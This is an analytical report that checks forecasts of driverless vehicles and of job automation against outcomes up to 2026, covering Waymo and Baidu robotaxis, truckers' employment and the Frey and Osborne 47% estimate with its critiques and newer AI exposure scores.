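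Hunt and Hunt regarded robots as one more kind of automated equipment, which would displace workers as earlier machines had. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at SRI International, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984) that AI would be different and would drastically reduce the need for human labour. Earlier machines had created new work for people, but intelligent machines might be able to do the new work too. Nilsson welcomed this because he believed most people would rather do something other than their jobs, but he thought society would need new ways to distribute income.

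Nilsson gave no date, so his forecast can't be checked for timing error. The number of Americans in work rose from about 105 million in 1984 to about 160 million in the mid-2020s, which shows only that the change he expected had not yet come. The rise also doesn't test his argument about new jobs, because for most of that time no machine could do a wide range of them. In 2005 Nilsson proposed the employment test, which measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably well.

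## Driving

Engineers first tried to automate driving as they had automated welding, by changing the surroundings to suit the machine. That failed, and in 2004 two economists argued that computers were unlikely to be able to drive in traffic. Six years later, Google announced that its test cars were doing this. Carmakers and technology companies then promised large numbers of driverless cars by about 2020. Driverless taxis opened to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, and by October 2026 they were running in 15 US cities but accounted for less than 0.01% of US driving.

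### The automated highway

At the 1939 New York World's Fair, General Motors showed a model of the America of 1960, with motorways where radio signals kept cars a safe distance apart. In the 1950s, General Motors and RCA tested cars that followed a cable buried in the road. The RAND panel of 1964 expected automated highways and car autopilots by 2002.

The idea got its best trial in August 1997, after Congress had asked for a working prototype. Eight Buicks drove in a tight column along 7.6 miles of motorway near San Diego, steering by magnets set into the road. The US Department of Transportation withdrew its support soon afterwards. Highway authorities had no reason to equip lanes that few cars could use, and drivers had no reason to buy equipment that worked on hardly any roads. It was also unclear who would pay for a pile-up. The department turned to safety aids that carmakers could sell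 in individual cars.

### Levy and Murnane's left turn

In the 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane asked which work computers would leave to people. One of their examples was a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Computers follow rules, so a computer can do a task only if somebody can express the task as rules.
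2. People often know how to do something without being able to state the rules they follow.
3. A driver is in this position. He takes in a constant stream of sights, sounds and sensations and acts on it without working through a list of instructions.
4. Cameras and other sensors could capture much of that information. But a left turn depends on so many factors that it is hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules that would reproduce the driver's behaviour.
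5. Driving in traffic will therefore be very hard to automate.

There was already evidence against Levy and Murnane's view. Brooks recalls that in 1987 a German team led by Ernst Dickmanns had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres at 90 km/h. But the van was on a motorway, where it didn't have to turn left across traffic. Levy and Murnane's view gained support in March 2004, when the US military's research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert and the best one covered about 7 of the 142 miles.

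Self-driving vehicles then improved quickly. Five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in October 2005. In November 2007, six completed a course through the streets of a disused air base, where they had to obey traffic laws among other moving cars. In October 2010, Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with a trained driver ready to take over.

The first premise failed. Software could learn to recognise a cyclist or predict a car's path from large numbers of recorded examples, so programmers did not have to find the rules. Engineers also did not have to reproduce the driver's behaviour. For example, a human driver guesses how fast a truck is approaching, but a car with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can calculate it. The second and third premises still hold, because drivers cannot say how they drive.

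Levy and Murnane were also right that the left turn was hard. In 2018 the news site The Information reported that Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, still had trouble with left turns near its Arizona depot. Levy and Murnane gave no date, so their mistake was about what machines could do rather than about timing.

### What companies promised

All the forecasters in this table had a product to sell or investors to persuade. If a forecast was for a large-scale service, a small service does not count as success, except where noted in the table.

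| Forecaster | Forecast | Date | Outcome | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google co-founder, 2012 | Ordinary people can ride in self-driving cars | 2017 | Selected riders from 2017, with a safety driver; public rides without one from 2020 | 0 or +3 |
| Nissan, 2013 | Several self-driving models on sale | 2020 | Not by 2026 | At least +6 |
| Chris Urmson, Google engineer, 2015 | His 11-year-old son will never need a driving licence (a goal) | 2019 | Not by 2026 | At least +7 |
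| Ford, 2016 | Robotaxis without steering wheels in commercial service | 2021 | Ford gave up in 2022 | At least +5 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft co-founder, 2016 | Most Lyft rides are in self-driving cars | 2021 | Not by 2026 | At least +5 |
| General Motors, 2017 | Robotaxis in big cities on a large scale | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise sold driverless rides in San Francisco from 2022; GM ended the service in 2024 | +3 for a small service |
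| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | At least 3,600 cars of all types in September 2026 | At least +4 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | None in 2020; about 30 in 2025, with an employee on board | At least +6 |

Even if Cruise's small service counts as a success for General Motors, the median error is at least five years. The RAND panel's errors were much larger, but these forecasters were looking only one to seven years ahead. In six of the eight cases, the delay has been at least as long as the forecast period.

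The table covers only well-known promises. Rodney Brooks has tracked a longer list of forecasts, which a website compiled in March 2017 from executives' statements. According to Brooks, 18 of 20 forecasts on the list had come due by January 2026, and none of them had come true. A few people in the industry were more careful. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said in January 2017 that no company was close to a car that could drive itself everywhere.

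### Consultants and independent experts

People who weren't selling cars mostly gave later dates or forecast a share of traffic instead of a product launch. As a result, few of their forecasts can be scored yet.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the engineers' association IEEE, 2012 | Up to 75% of cars on the road are self-driving | 2040 | Unresolved |
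| Steven Shladover, University of California, Berkeley, 2016 | Cars that can drive themselves anywhere, in all conditions | 2075 | Unresolved |
| McKinsey, consultancy, 2016 | Up to 15% of new cars are fully self-driving | 2030 | Unresolved, far off |
| RethinkX, think tank, 2017 | Self-driving fleets provide 95% of US passenger miles | 2030 | Unresolved, far off |

Independent forecasters were not always cautious. RethinkX's date depended on early approval by regulators. Even with every approval granted, the fleets' share of American mileage would have to grow about elevenfold each year from 2026 to reach 95% in 2030. Shladover had worked on automated highways for decades, including the San Diego trial, and knew that a demonstration can be far from a working service.

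### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks made his 2018 forecasts in response to what he saw as hype about the technology. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year.

| Prediction | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A motorway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | None by 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2022 | Public service in Phoenix suburbs in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2022 |
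| The same in ten major US cities, over larger areas | 2025 | Five cities in 2025, more than ten in 2026 |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | 15 cities by October 2026 |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within an area | 2032 | Something close to it in San Francisco by the start of 2025 |
| A major city closes a sizeable district to human drivers | 2027 (and by 2031) | None by 2026 |

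The first dispute was over the second prediction. Waymo opened its service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, to the public in October 2020, with nobody in the driver's seat. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, refused to count this as fulfilling the prediction because employees watched the cars remotely and Waymo would not confirm that each employee watched more than one car. The original post had not mentioned remote staff, and Brooks added the condition about them in the 2019 update.

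In mid-2026 he relaxed it. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, accepted services with remote helpers for the 50-city prediction and declared it correct 18 months early, since Waymo could not plausibly reach 50 cities by the end of 2027. That is probably right. But he changed the standard only where it could not hurt him. If it applied to every prediction, the one for 2032 would be about eight years too pessimistic. The one for 2022 would do better than Brooks allows, because Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco that June, at night and in good weather only. Chandler is not a major city, so on this reading he named the right year. (His 2026 posts give the date as 2021, but the original says 2022.)

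Brooks has another defence, which he uses less often. He wrote in his 2018 post that the milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reported that the division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division also includes other ventures, so these figures do not show whether taxi rides make money, but they hardly suggest a profitable business.

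The form of the predictions also makes Brooks's record look better. "No earlier than 2021" remains correct however late the event is, even if it never happens. Brooks had expected driverless cars to get onto motorways by using reserved lanes, but by 2021 he could find nobody working on them. He thinks his predictions as a whole were slightly too optimistic. Apart from the 2032 date, the clearest case where he was too cautious came in mid-2026, when he expected Waymo to end the year in ten major cities. It was in 15 by October.

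Other people declared the sceptics right too soon. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described them as "ultimately validated" after the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. But California had suspended only Cruise, one of whose cars had dragged an injured pedestrian, and Waymo continued to operate.

### From demonstration to service

Ten years passed between Google's announcement of its self-driving cars and rides for the public, and most of that time went into handling situations that rarely occur in a test drive. Crashes in the United States kill about one person per 92 million miles driven. Google's 140,000 test miles showed that its cars could handle ordinary driving, but were far too few to show whether they were safer than human drivers.

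Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND worked out in 2016 how many miles would be enough. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that a fleet does better than human drivers, a tester needs enough miles for that chance to be only 5% at the human rate:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = 3.0 / *r* = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

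A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance of about 275 million miles, and a single death would mean starting a longer test. Waymo's cars had passed 300 million miles without human drivers by October 2026, according to Alphabet's chief executive, cited in 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). But people have died in at least two crashes involving Waymo cars, although other vehicles appear to have started both. With two deaths, the test requires about 580 million miles. At the 50 million miles a quarter reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), Waymo would need another year and a half or so, if nobody else died.

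Mapping is one reason why robotaxi services spread city by city. Before a launch, Waymo's staff drive through the streets to record lanes, kerbs and signals, and the software later compares this map with what the sensors detect. Unlike a software update, this work has to be repeated in each new place. For its planned service in Germany, the company was to start with mapping and tests by specialist drivers, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

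**Remote assistance** covers cases that the software cannot resolve. A worker looks at the camera images and tells the car, for example, to treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that this was believed to happen every few miles. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports a much lower rate in California, with 161,824 stops for remote help in the third quarter of 2026, or one per 206 miles. The count may leave out quick confirmations given while a car is moving. If each stop takes two minutes of a worker's time and the cars average 15 miles an hour, the time workers spend helping equals about 0.25% of the cars' driving time. Nearly all of the driving is therefore automated, though people still clean, charge and rescue the cars.

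Many self-driving cars can need help at once, a weakness the averages don't show. Human drivers also make mistakes, but they don't usually all make the same one at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent more requests for confirmation than the staff could answer, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

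Regulators can react to such failures by stopping a whole fleet. Many robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in Wuhan at the end of March 2026, and the service there suspended commercial rides. In November the service was running road tests to prepare for a gradual return, according to *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Waymo took its cars off US motorways for more than two months in mid-2026 after several safety incidents.

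A robotaxi operator pays for an equipped car instead of a driver, so the car's cost matters. In 2021, Waymo's then chief executive compared the price of a fully equipped vehicle with that of a Mercedes S-Class. If that means $150,000, and the car gives 20 paid rides a day for five years, the vehicle costs about $4.10 per ride. Baidu put the price of its sixth-generation car at 204,600 yuan (roughly $28,000), or about 80 cents per ride on the same assumptions. Baidu's chief executive said in August 2025 that a car in Wuhan earned enough to cover its direct running costs. Waymo is also introducing a cheaper model and had about 300 in service by August 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).

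### Driverless vehicles at the end of 2026

Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. In September 2026 it gave 1.53 million in California alone, 50% more than a year earlier. Growth within 2026 was weaker, with weekly rides in September only 8% higher than in April. Waymo's cars drove 48% of their California miles that quarter without a passenger.

Waymo does not publish its fleet size by city. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reproduces Bloomberg's estimates for September: more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix, 300 in Austin and smaller numbers elsewhere, for a total of at least 3,600. Some of the newer services started with a limited group of customers. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), anyone could order a ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa starting on 14 October.

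Baidu's Apollo Go is the best-documented service in China. 杨 (2026) reports in *百度Q3财报* that it drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter and had a presence in 30 cities worldwide. Baidu is only testing in some of those cities, so the count is not comparable with Waymo's 15. Two other Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, each had more than 1,000 robotaxis by early 2026.

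Trucks are several years behind. In December 2021 the American company TuSimple sent one along 80 miles of Arizona roads with nobody on board, but it never built a service. Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Within weeks, at the truck maker's request, it put a person back in the driver's seat to observe but not drive. By October its trucks had covered 100,000 driverless miles, whereas America's articulated trucks drive nearly 200 billion miles a year.

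The best safety evidence concerns injuries, which are common enough to compare. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that across 56.7 million miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it published its data and methods. California's regulator, which counts even slight contacts, recorded 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of data. Baidu's chief executive has said that Apollo Go is about ten times as safe as a human driver, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026), but there is less support for this claim.

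Driverless cars took 15% of spending on ride-hailing in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, according to estimates by the data firm YipitData in Darth Sahara (2026), in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*. But at 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo accounts for only about 0.006% of the roughly 3.3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. That share would have to double every year, nearly 14 times in a row, to reach 75% in about 2040, the date given by the IEEE's members. Such growth can soon slow, as it did for sales of factory robots in the 1980s.

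### Drivers' jobs

Forecasts of mass unemployment among truckers soon followed the carmakers' promises. In September 2016, the *Los Angeles Times* said in a headline that robots could replace 1.7 million American truckers in the next decade. That December, President Obama's economic advisers estimated that automated vehicles would threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million US jobs, though they gave no date. In 2017, the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, warned that driverless trucks could make up to 4.4 million of 6.4 million drivers' jobs in the US and Europe unnecessary by 2030.

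The decade in the headline ended in September 2026 without the predicted job losses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.7 million heavy-truck drivers in 2016 and nearly 2.1 million in 2024, and their median pay rose by about 6% after inflation. There were hardly any driverless trucks, so these figures don't show how such trucks would affect employment. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median date of 2027 for machines being able to drive a truck. Even if they were right, there would have been almost no time for 1.7 million jobs to disappear within the decade.

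The large estimates also counted too many jobs. The sociologist Steve Viscelli, who had worked as a trucker, concluded in 2018 that about 294,000 long-distance jobs were at serious risk. Many other trucking jobs involve city streets, loading, paperwork or dealing with customers. The economists Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco similarly pointed out in 2020 that truckers do much besides driving.

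Taxi drivers are likely to feel the effect first. A full-time ride-hailing driver who completes two trips an hour gives about 80 rides a week, so Waymo's 357,000 weekly rides in California equal the work of roughly 4,500 such drivers. Drivers did not lose all of those rides, because some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or driven themselves. Most ride-hailing drivers are self-employed and many work part-time, so a loss of this size would probably reduce their trips and earnings before it appeared in job statistics.

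### Scoring the forecasts by stage

| Stage | Taxis | Trucks | How the forecasts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | By 2010, with a safety driver | 2021 | Levy and Murnane doubted it in 2004 |
| Technical feasibility | By 2020 in mapped areas with remote help; not by 2026 everywhere | By 2025 on a few routes | Shladover's 2075 is unresolved |
| Commercial service | 2020 | 2025 | Brin and General Motors: +3. Brooks: 0 for a limited service, about −8 for a general one |
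| Widespread use | Not by 2026 | Not by 2026 | Waymo: at least +4. Lyft: at least +5. Musk: at least +6 |
| Employment effect | Possible in a few cities, not yet measured | None visible | The 2016 headline about truckers: wrong by its date |

Companies' forecasts were most accurate about whether a service would exist and least accurate about its size. Brooks correctly predicted that services would spread slowly, but he expected the first good one much later than it came. It is harder to tell whether independent experts in general did better than people selling the technology, because almost all the independent forecasts whose dates have passed are his, and he also founded robot companies, though none that made cars.

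## Forecasts of job loss from 2013, checked against employment

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published the most cited estimate of how many jobs machines could take over. Their estimate, which covered workers such as taxi, bus and delivery drivers, put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Total US employment has grown since 2013. The occupations they rated as high-risk have mostly grown more slowly than others, but an older, simpler measure identifies the slow-growing occupations at least as well. Frey and Osborne also expected creative and social work to be among the last to be automated, but computers could write and hold conversations before robots could clean a kitchen.

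### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, worked as follows:

1. They took 702 occupations from O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks of each occupation and the abilities it requires.
2. They picked the 70 occupations they felt surest about and labelled them by hand, together with a group of machine-learning researchers. An occupation got a 1 if the best equipment of the day could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and otherwise a 0. The 37 occupations that got a 1 included taxi drivers, cashiers, dishwashers and accountants. The 33 that got a 0 included surgeons, plumbers and waiters.
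3. They named three bottlenecks, meaning abilities that machines lacked, and chose nine O*NET ratings to represent them. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stood for creative intelligence. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence.
4. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict the labels from the nine ratings. It gives each occupation a number *f* and converts this into a probability, *P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*)). If *f* is 0, the probability is 50%, and if *f* is 2, it is 88%.
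5. They ran the classifier on all 702 occupations and called those with a probability of at least 0.7 high-risk. These employed 47% of US workers, or about 65 million people.

Frey and Osborne checked the classifier by training it on half of the 70 occupations and testing it on the other half. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it ranked the two correctly about 89% of the time. The labels were therefore consistent with the nine ratings, but may still have been wrong.

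### What the figure was meant to predict

Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation, public resistance and the new tasks people take on when machines take over old ones. Their 47% was an estimate of technical feasibility, so critics cannot refute it by pointing out that 65 million Americans still have their jobs.

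But "The Future of Employment" also called its probabilities "a rough timeline" and said that computers would probably replace workers in high-probability occupations relatively soon. In a first wave, computers would replace most workers in transport and logistics and the bulk of office support staff. Progress would then slow until engineers overcame the technical bottlenecks to further automation. If this is right, employment figures should show high-risk occupations at least growing more slowly than others.

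The disclaimer also does not apply to the labels, which described the equipment available in 2013. Taxi drivers, for example, were wrongly labeled 1, since the public could not ride in a driverless taxi until seven years later.

The probabilities are almost impossible to score because they have no deadline. An occupation that machines have not taken over by 2033 might still be automated in 2050. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that nobody can check a rating until the occupation has been automated.

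### Problems with the labels

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, doubted that the people who labelled the occupations knew enough about them. Accountants and auditors got a 1, for example, although their tasks in O*NET include interviewing staff, advising managers and designing accounting systems. The labellers also had to assume that the necessary data was available, but collecting information is a large part of many jobs. Gathering information was of average or above-average importance in 12 of the 13 non-routine office and professional occupations that got a 1.

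The results for manual work contradict Frey and Osborne's theory that dexterity is a bottleneck to automation, which implies that occupations needing a lot of it should have low probabilities. Manual dexterity averaged 36 on a 100-point scale in the high-risk group and 22 in the low-risk group. This is probably because jobs that need little creativity or social skill are often manual. The classifier learned to rate such jobs as high-risk, and their dexterity ratings did little to lower the probabilities. Housekeeping cleaners, for example, had been labelled 0, but the classifier gave them 0.69, just below the high-risk cut-off.

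The share of workers counted as at high risk depends heavily on that cut-off. Coelli and Borland calculated that it would be 64% with a cut-off of 0.5 and only 31% with one of 0.9. They also attributed the two waves to the method, because a classifier of this kind, trained on a nearly even split of ones and zeros, tends to push probabilities towards 0 and 1.

### Counting tasks instead of occupations

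Frey and Osborne treated everyone in an occupation as equally replaceable. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) instead used a survey in which workers reported their tasks. It estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities, then gave each worker a separate probability. A bookkeeper who only enters invoices could therefore get a higher probability than one who also negotiates with suppliers.

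With this method, Arntz and colleagues found that an average of 9% of jobs were automatable across 21 countries. The figure was 6% in Korea and 12% in Austria. A later version of the analysis gave 9% for the United States, less than a fifth of Frey and Osborne's estimate.

Jobs do differ within an occupation, but that may not explain most of the gap. According to Coelli and Borland, the survey used only 39 broad occupational groups, which blurred the differences between occupations. Suppose half the workers in a group are in an occupation rated 0.95 and half are in one rated 0.30. Frey and Osborne would count half of them as high-risk. If the survey data don't separate the two occupations, every worker is rated about 0.63, and none crosses the high-risk threshold of 0.7.

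The 9% estimate is also not an independent check on Frey and Osborne's, since it starts from their probabilities. Neither estimate has a date, so employment figures cannot show which is more accurate.

### Did high-risk occupations lose jobs?

Coelli and Borland compared the probabilities with changes in US employment between 2013 and 2018 in 701 occupations. Employment rose by about 7% in high-risk occupations and 11% in the others, a gap small enough to be due to chance. When they used the full range of probabilities instead of two groups, employment in an occupation rated 1 grew by 6.6 percentage points less than in one rated 0. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the probabilities explained only 2.4% of the variation in growth between occupations.

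They then tested whether the ratings added anything to an older approach, which David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had published in 2003. It classifies tasks as routine (following explicit rules) or non-routine, and as mental or manual. Employment in routine mental occupations, such as cashiers and data entry clerks, grew by only about 1%, while the other three groups grew by 11–12%. These four categories explained 8.2% of the variation, and adding Frey and Osborne's probabilities raised this to 8.4%. Levy and Murnane were wrong about the left turn, but their categories predicted employment better than Frey and Osborne's probabilities, which were designed to replace them.

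Five years is a short time to test a claim about a decade or two, and technology is only one influence on employment. Frey and Osborne rated personal care aides as high-risk, but the number of aides rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million. An ageing population needed more of them whether or not machines could help. The effects of the two approaches are also hard to separate, because 81% of routine mental jobs were in high-risk occupations.

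Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez found a clearer pattern in a study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They followed employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019, using risk estimates developed from Frey and Osborne's method. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and by 18% in low-risk ones. Yet overall employment rose in every country, and it rose faster in countries that started with more high-risk jobs. The ranking of occupations therefore helped predict which ones would grow more slowly, but not how employment would change in a whole country. As Epoch AI points out, comparisons of this kind cannot separate the effects of AI from those of older software and robots.

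Handel, whose study showed translators' jobs growing until 2018, looked at occupations that commentators often describe as hurt by automation. According to Conversable Economist's *Technology and Job Categories in Decline* (2022), he used data from 1999 until just before the pandemic, along with official projections to 2029. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2022) summarised the result as "little evidence of dramatic trends". This is good evidence against the idea that job losses were already under way before the pandemic, but the sample is small and was determined by which occupations commentators chose to discuss. The projections are even weaker evidence because, as Frey and Osborne had already noted, the Bureau assumes normal technological progress, which they thought would not continue.

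### Asking workers how automated their jobs are

Employment can change for many reasons, so a measure of automation itself would be a better test. The O*NET database includes workers' ratings of how automated their current job is, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). *Predicting Job Automation* (Sampson, 2024) compared the ratings in the 2011 and 2023 editions for 397 jobs with recent updates. Ratings fell in 61% of the jobs and rose in 38%, and the average rating fell by 0.12 points.

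Frey and Osborne's probabilities explained about 10% of the differences in automation between jobs in 2023, while the 2011 answers alone explained 46%. The probabilities explained none of the change in automation between 2011 and 2023, and only a little of it once Sampson controlled for how automated each job had been in 2011.

American work is unlikely to have become less automated in those years. Sampson suggests that workers stop noticing familiar technology, so somebody who once counted a word processor as automation no longer does. Jobs that machines take over completely also drop out of the survey, because no workers remain to answer it. These problems make the fall in the average nearly worthless as evidence. They affect the comparison between jobs less, unless standards shifted more in some occupations than in others.

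Sampson also found that the least automated jobs in 2011 were the most likely to show an increase, and suggests that AI may be reaching skilled work. Sampling error could also explain the pattern. The 2011 figures came from about 32 people per job on average, so some were too low by chance and would have risen in the next survey anyway.

### Employment from 2019 to 2024

The most recent test covers a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. Broady and colleagues grouped 70 US occupations by Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation and compared their employment in 2019 and 2024. The medians in the table are calculated from the study's figures for each occupation.

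| Risk group | Occupations | Number that lost jobs | Average change in employment | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or more) | 36 | 21 | −3% | −3.5% |
| Moderate (0.3 to 0.7) | 18 | 11 | −6% | −7.5% |
| Low (under 0.3) | 16 | 8 | +8% | +0.5% |

Low-risk occupations did best, as Frey and Osborne's ranking implies, but the moderate-risk group did worse than the high-risk one. Much of that difference comes from a 131% rise in the number of fashion and other models. Without them, the average change for the high-risk group would be about −6%, the same as for the moderate-risk group.

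These averages weight every occupation equally, however few people work in it. Prosthodontists, a small group of dentists who fit crowns and dentures, gained 55% and count as much as all the country's customer service representatives. This is why the low-risk group's average gain is 8% but its median gain is almost zero.

The sample is also unusual, because Broady and colleagues chose occupations from the 40 highest and 40 lowest in a newer ranking of how useful a chatbot is for each kind of work. That leaves out most occupations, including cashiers and long-distance truck drivers. The period studied includes the pandemic.

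Some individual ratings look accurate. Telemarketers, rated 0.99 for probability of automation, lost 51% of their jobs, and switchboard operators, rated 0.96, lost 47%. But the number of forklift drivers, who were rated 0.93, grew by 28%. Average wages in the high-risk group rose by 26%. Excluding people who work as models, they rose by about 23%, roughly in line with consumer prices.

### Creativity and social skill after language models

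Frey and Osborne thought computers were unlikely to replace workers in highly creative or social occupations over the next decade or two. They wrote that a computer would need knowledge as rich as a person's to make a subtle joke, and that chatbots had so far failed to convince the judges of an annual contest that they were human.

Language models acquired much of that knowledge from text. Broady and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people rated ChatGPT's jokes as at least as funny as those written by people. In another study, several language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with about 56% for people. These results show that the bottlenecks had weakened within about ten years, at least for text. Since the exercises were written, they don't show that a chatbot can calm a frightened patient or persuade a hostile committee.

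Frey and Osborne foresaw automated programming early. In 2013, they wrote that large collections of code might eventually let algorithms learn to write programs from a person's description, and that computers might soon do much of software engineers' work. By early 2026, Spotify said its best developers were no longer writing code themselves.

The 2013 forecasters' caution about robots' dexterity and vision has held up better. They expected robots to keep having trouble with clutter, irregular objects and their own mistakes, and in ordinary homes robots still do. Broady and colleagues describe robots that play badminton or recover after dropping something, but these are demonstrations, and most manual workers face more varied conditions.

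So Frey and Osborne got the order of the two waves wrong. Language models could do many creative and social tasks while people still drove nearly all trucks and washed dishes in restaurants. Their predictions about occupations have so far been more accurate than their reasoning. Between 2019 and 2024, employment rose by 4% among writers and by 15% among public relations specialists, both of which they had rated as low-risk. Language models could draft articles and press releases, but employers still wanted people to do the rest of the job.

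### Newer exposure scores

Researchers developed new exposure scores in response to language models. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system like ChatGPT could at least halve the time a task takes. As Epoch AI explains, both people and GPT-4 rated the tasks, and their ratings largely agreed. Mathematicians, accountants and journalists were among the most exposed occupations. The researchers defined physical work as unexposed.

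Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) matched 200,000 anonymous conversations that people had with the company's Copilot chatbot in 2024 to work activities in O*NET. An occupation's "AI applicability" score is higher if people use Copilot for many of its activities, if Copilot completes them successfully and if it can do a large part of each one.

The table compares this score with the older probabilities, using figures from Broady and colleagues. The two scales differ, so only the order of the occupations is comparable.

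| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | AI applicability score | Change in employment, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 0.40 | −51% |
| Roofers | 0.90 | 0.01 | +5% |
| Dishwashers | 0.77 | 0.02 | −8% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | 0.44 | −7% |
| Public relations specialists | 0.18 | 0.36 | +15% |
| Editors | 0.06 | 0.37 | −1% |
| Mathematicians | 0.05 | 0.39 | −16% |
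| Writers and authors | 0.04 | 0.45 | +4% |

Writers and mathematicians moved from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top, while roofers and dishwashers moved in the opposite direction. Part of the change reflects what machines had learned to do. The rest comes from what the researchers measured, which was Copilot use and so would rate roofing low even if robots could do it. Interpreters and translators, whose employment fell after 2019, had only a moderate rating of 0.38 in the older ranking.

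Broady and colleagues found that total employment rose by 4% between 2019 and 2024 in the occupations with the highest applicability scores, and fell by about 1% in those with the lowest. Employment in the highest-scoring group fell slightly in 2024, from 8.66 million to 8.62 million. But chatbots had been widely available for only two years, and demand for work can grow when it becomes cheaper, as happened in weaving.

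Exposure scores are also inconsistent with each other. Epoch AI compared several from before ChatGPT and found that the most closely matched pair of AI-focused measures shared only 8% of their variation, a correlation of about 0.28, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Other pairs were not correlated at all.

The lists have different occupations at the top. Edward Felten and colleagues linked AI's performance on standard tests to human abilities, and their top occupations included genetic counsellors and actuaries. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues rated work activities for their suitability for machine learning, and their top occupations included concierges and morticians. Michael Webb looked for overlaps between job descriptions and the text of AI patents, and his included chemical engineers and optometrists.

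The scores may capture different aspects of AI, so they need not all be wrong, and there is some evidence that they are informative. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that US companies with more work exposed to AI advertised more AI jobs and fewer of the jobs at risk. The result held for all three measures, though less firmly for Brynjolfsson's. Felten's and Webb's measures also gave fairly high scores to most of the occupations in which language models saved time in later experiments. But a particular occupation can still be at high risk in one respectable ranking and at low risk in another.

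### The experts who split 48 to 52

Shortly after Frey and Osborne published their estimate, the Pew Research Center asked experts whether AI and robots would have displaced more jobs than they had created by 2025. Of the 1,896 answers, 48% were yes and 52% were no (Smith, Anderson and Rainie, 2014, *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs*).

Pew collected the answers between November 2013 and January 2014. It invited more than 12,000 people, including subscribers to its own mailing list, and let them decide whether to take part. Only 19% of participants in the wider canvass called themselves research scientists, and a third gave their main field as "other". Smith and colleagues warned that the results represented only the people who answered.

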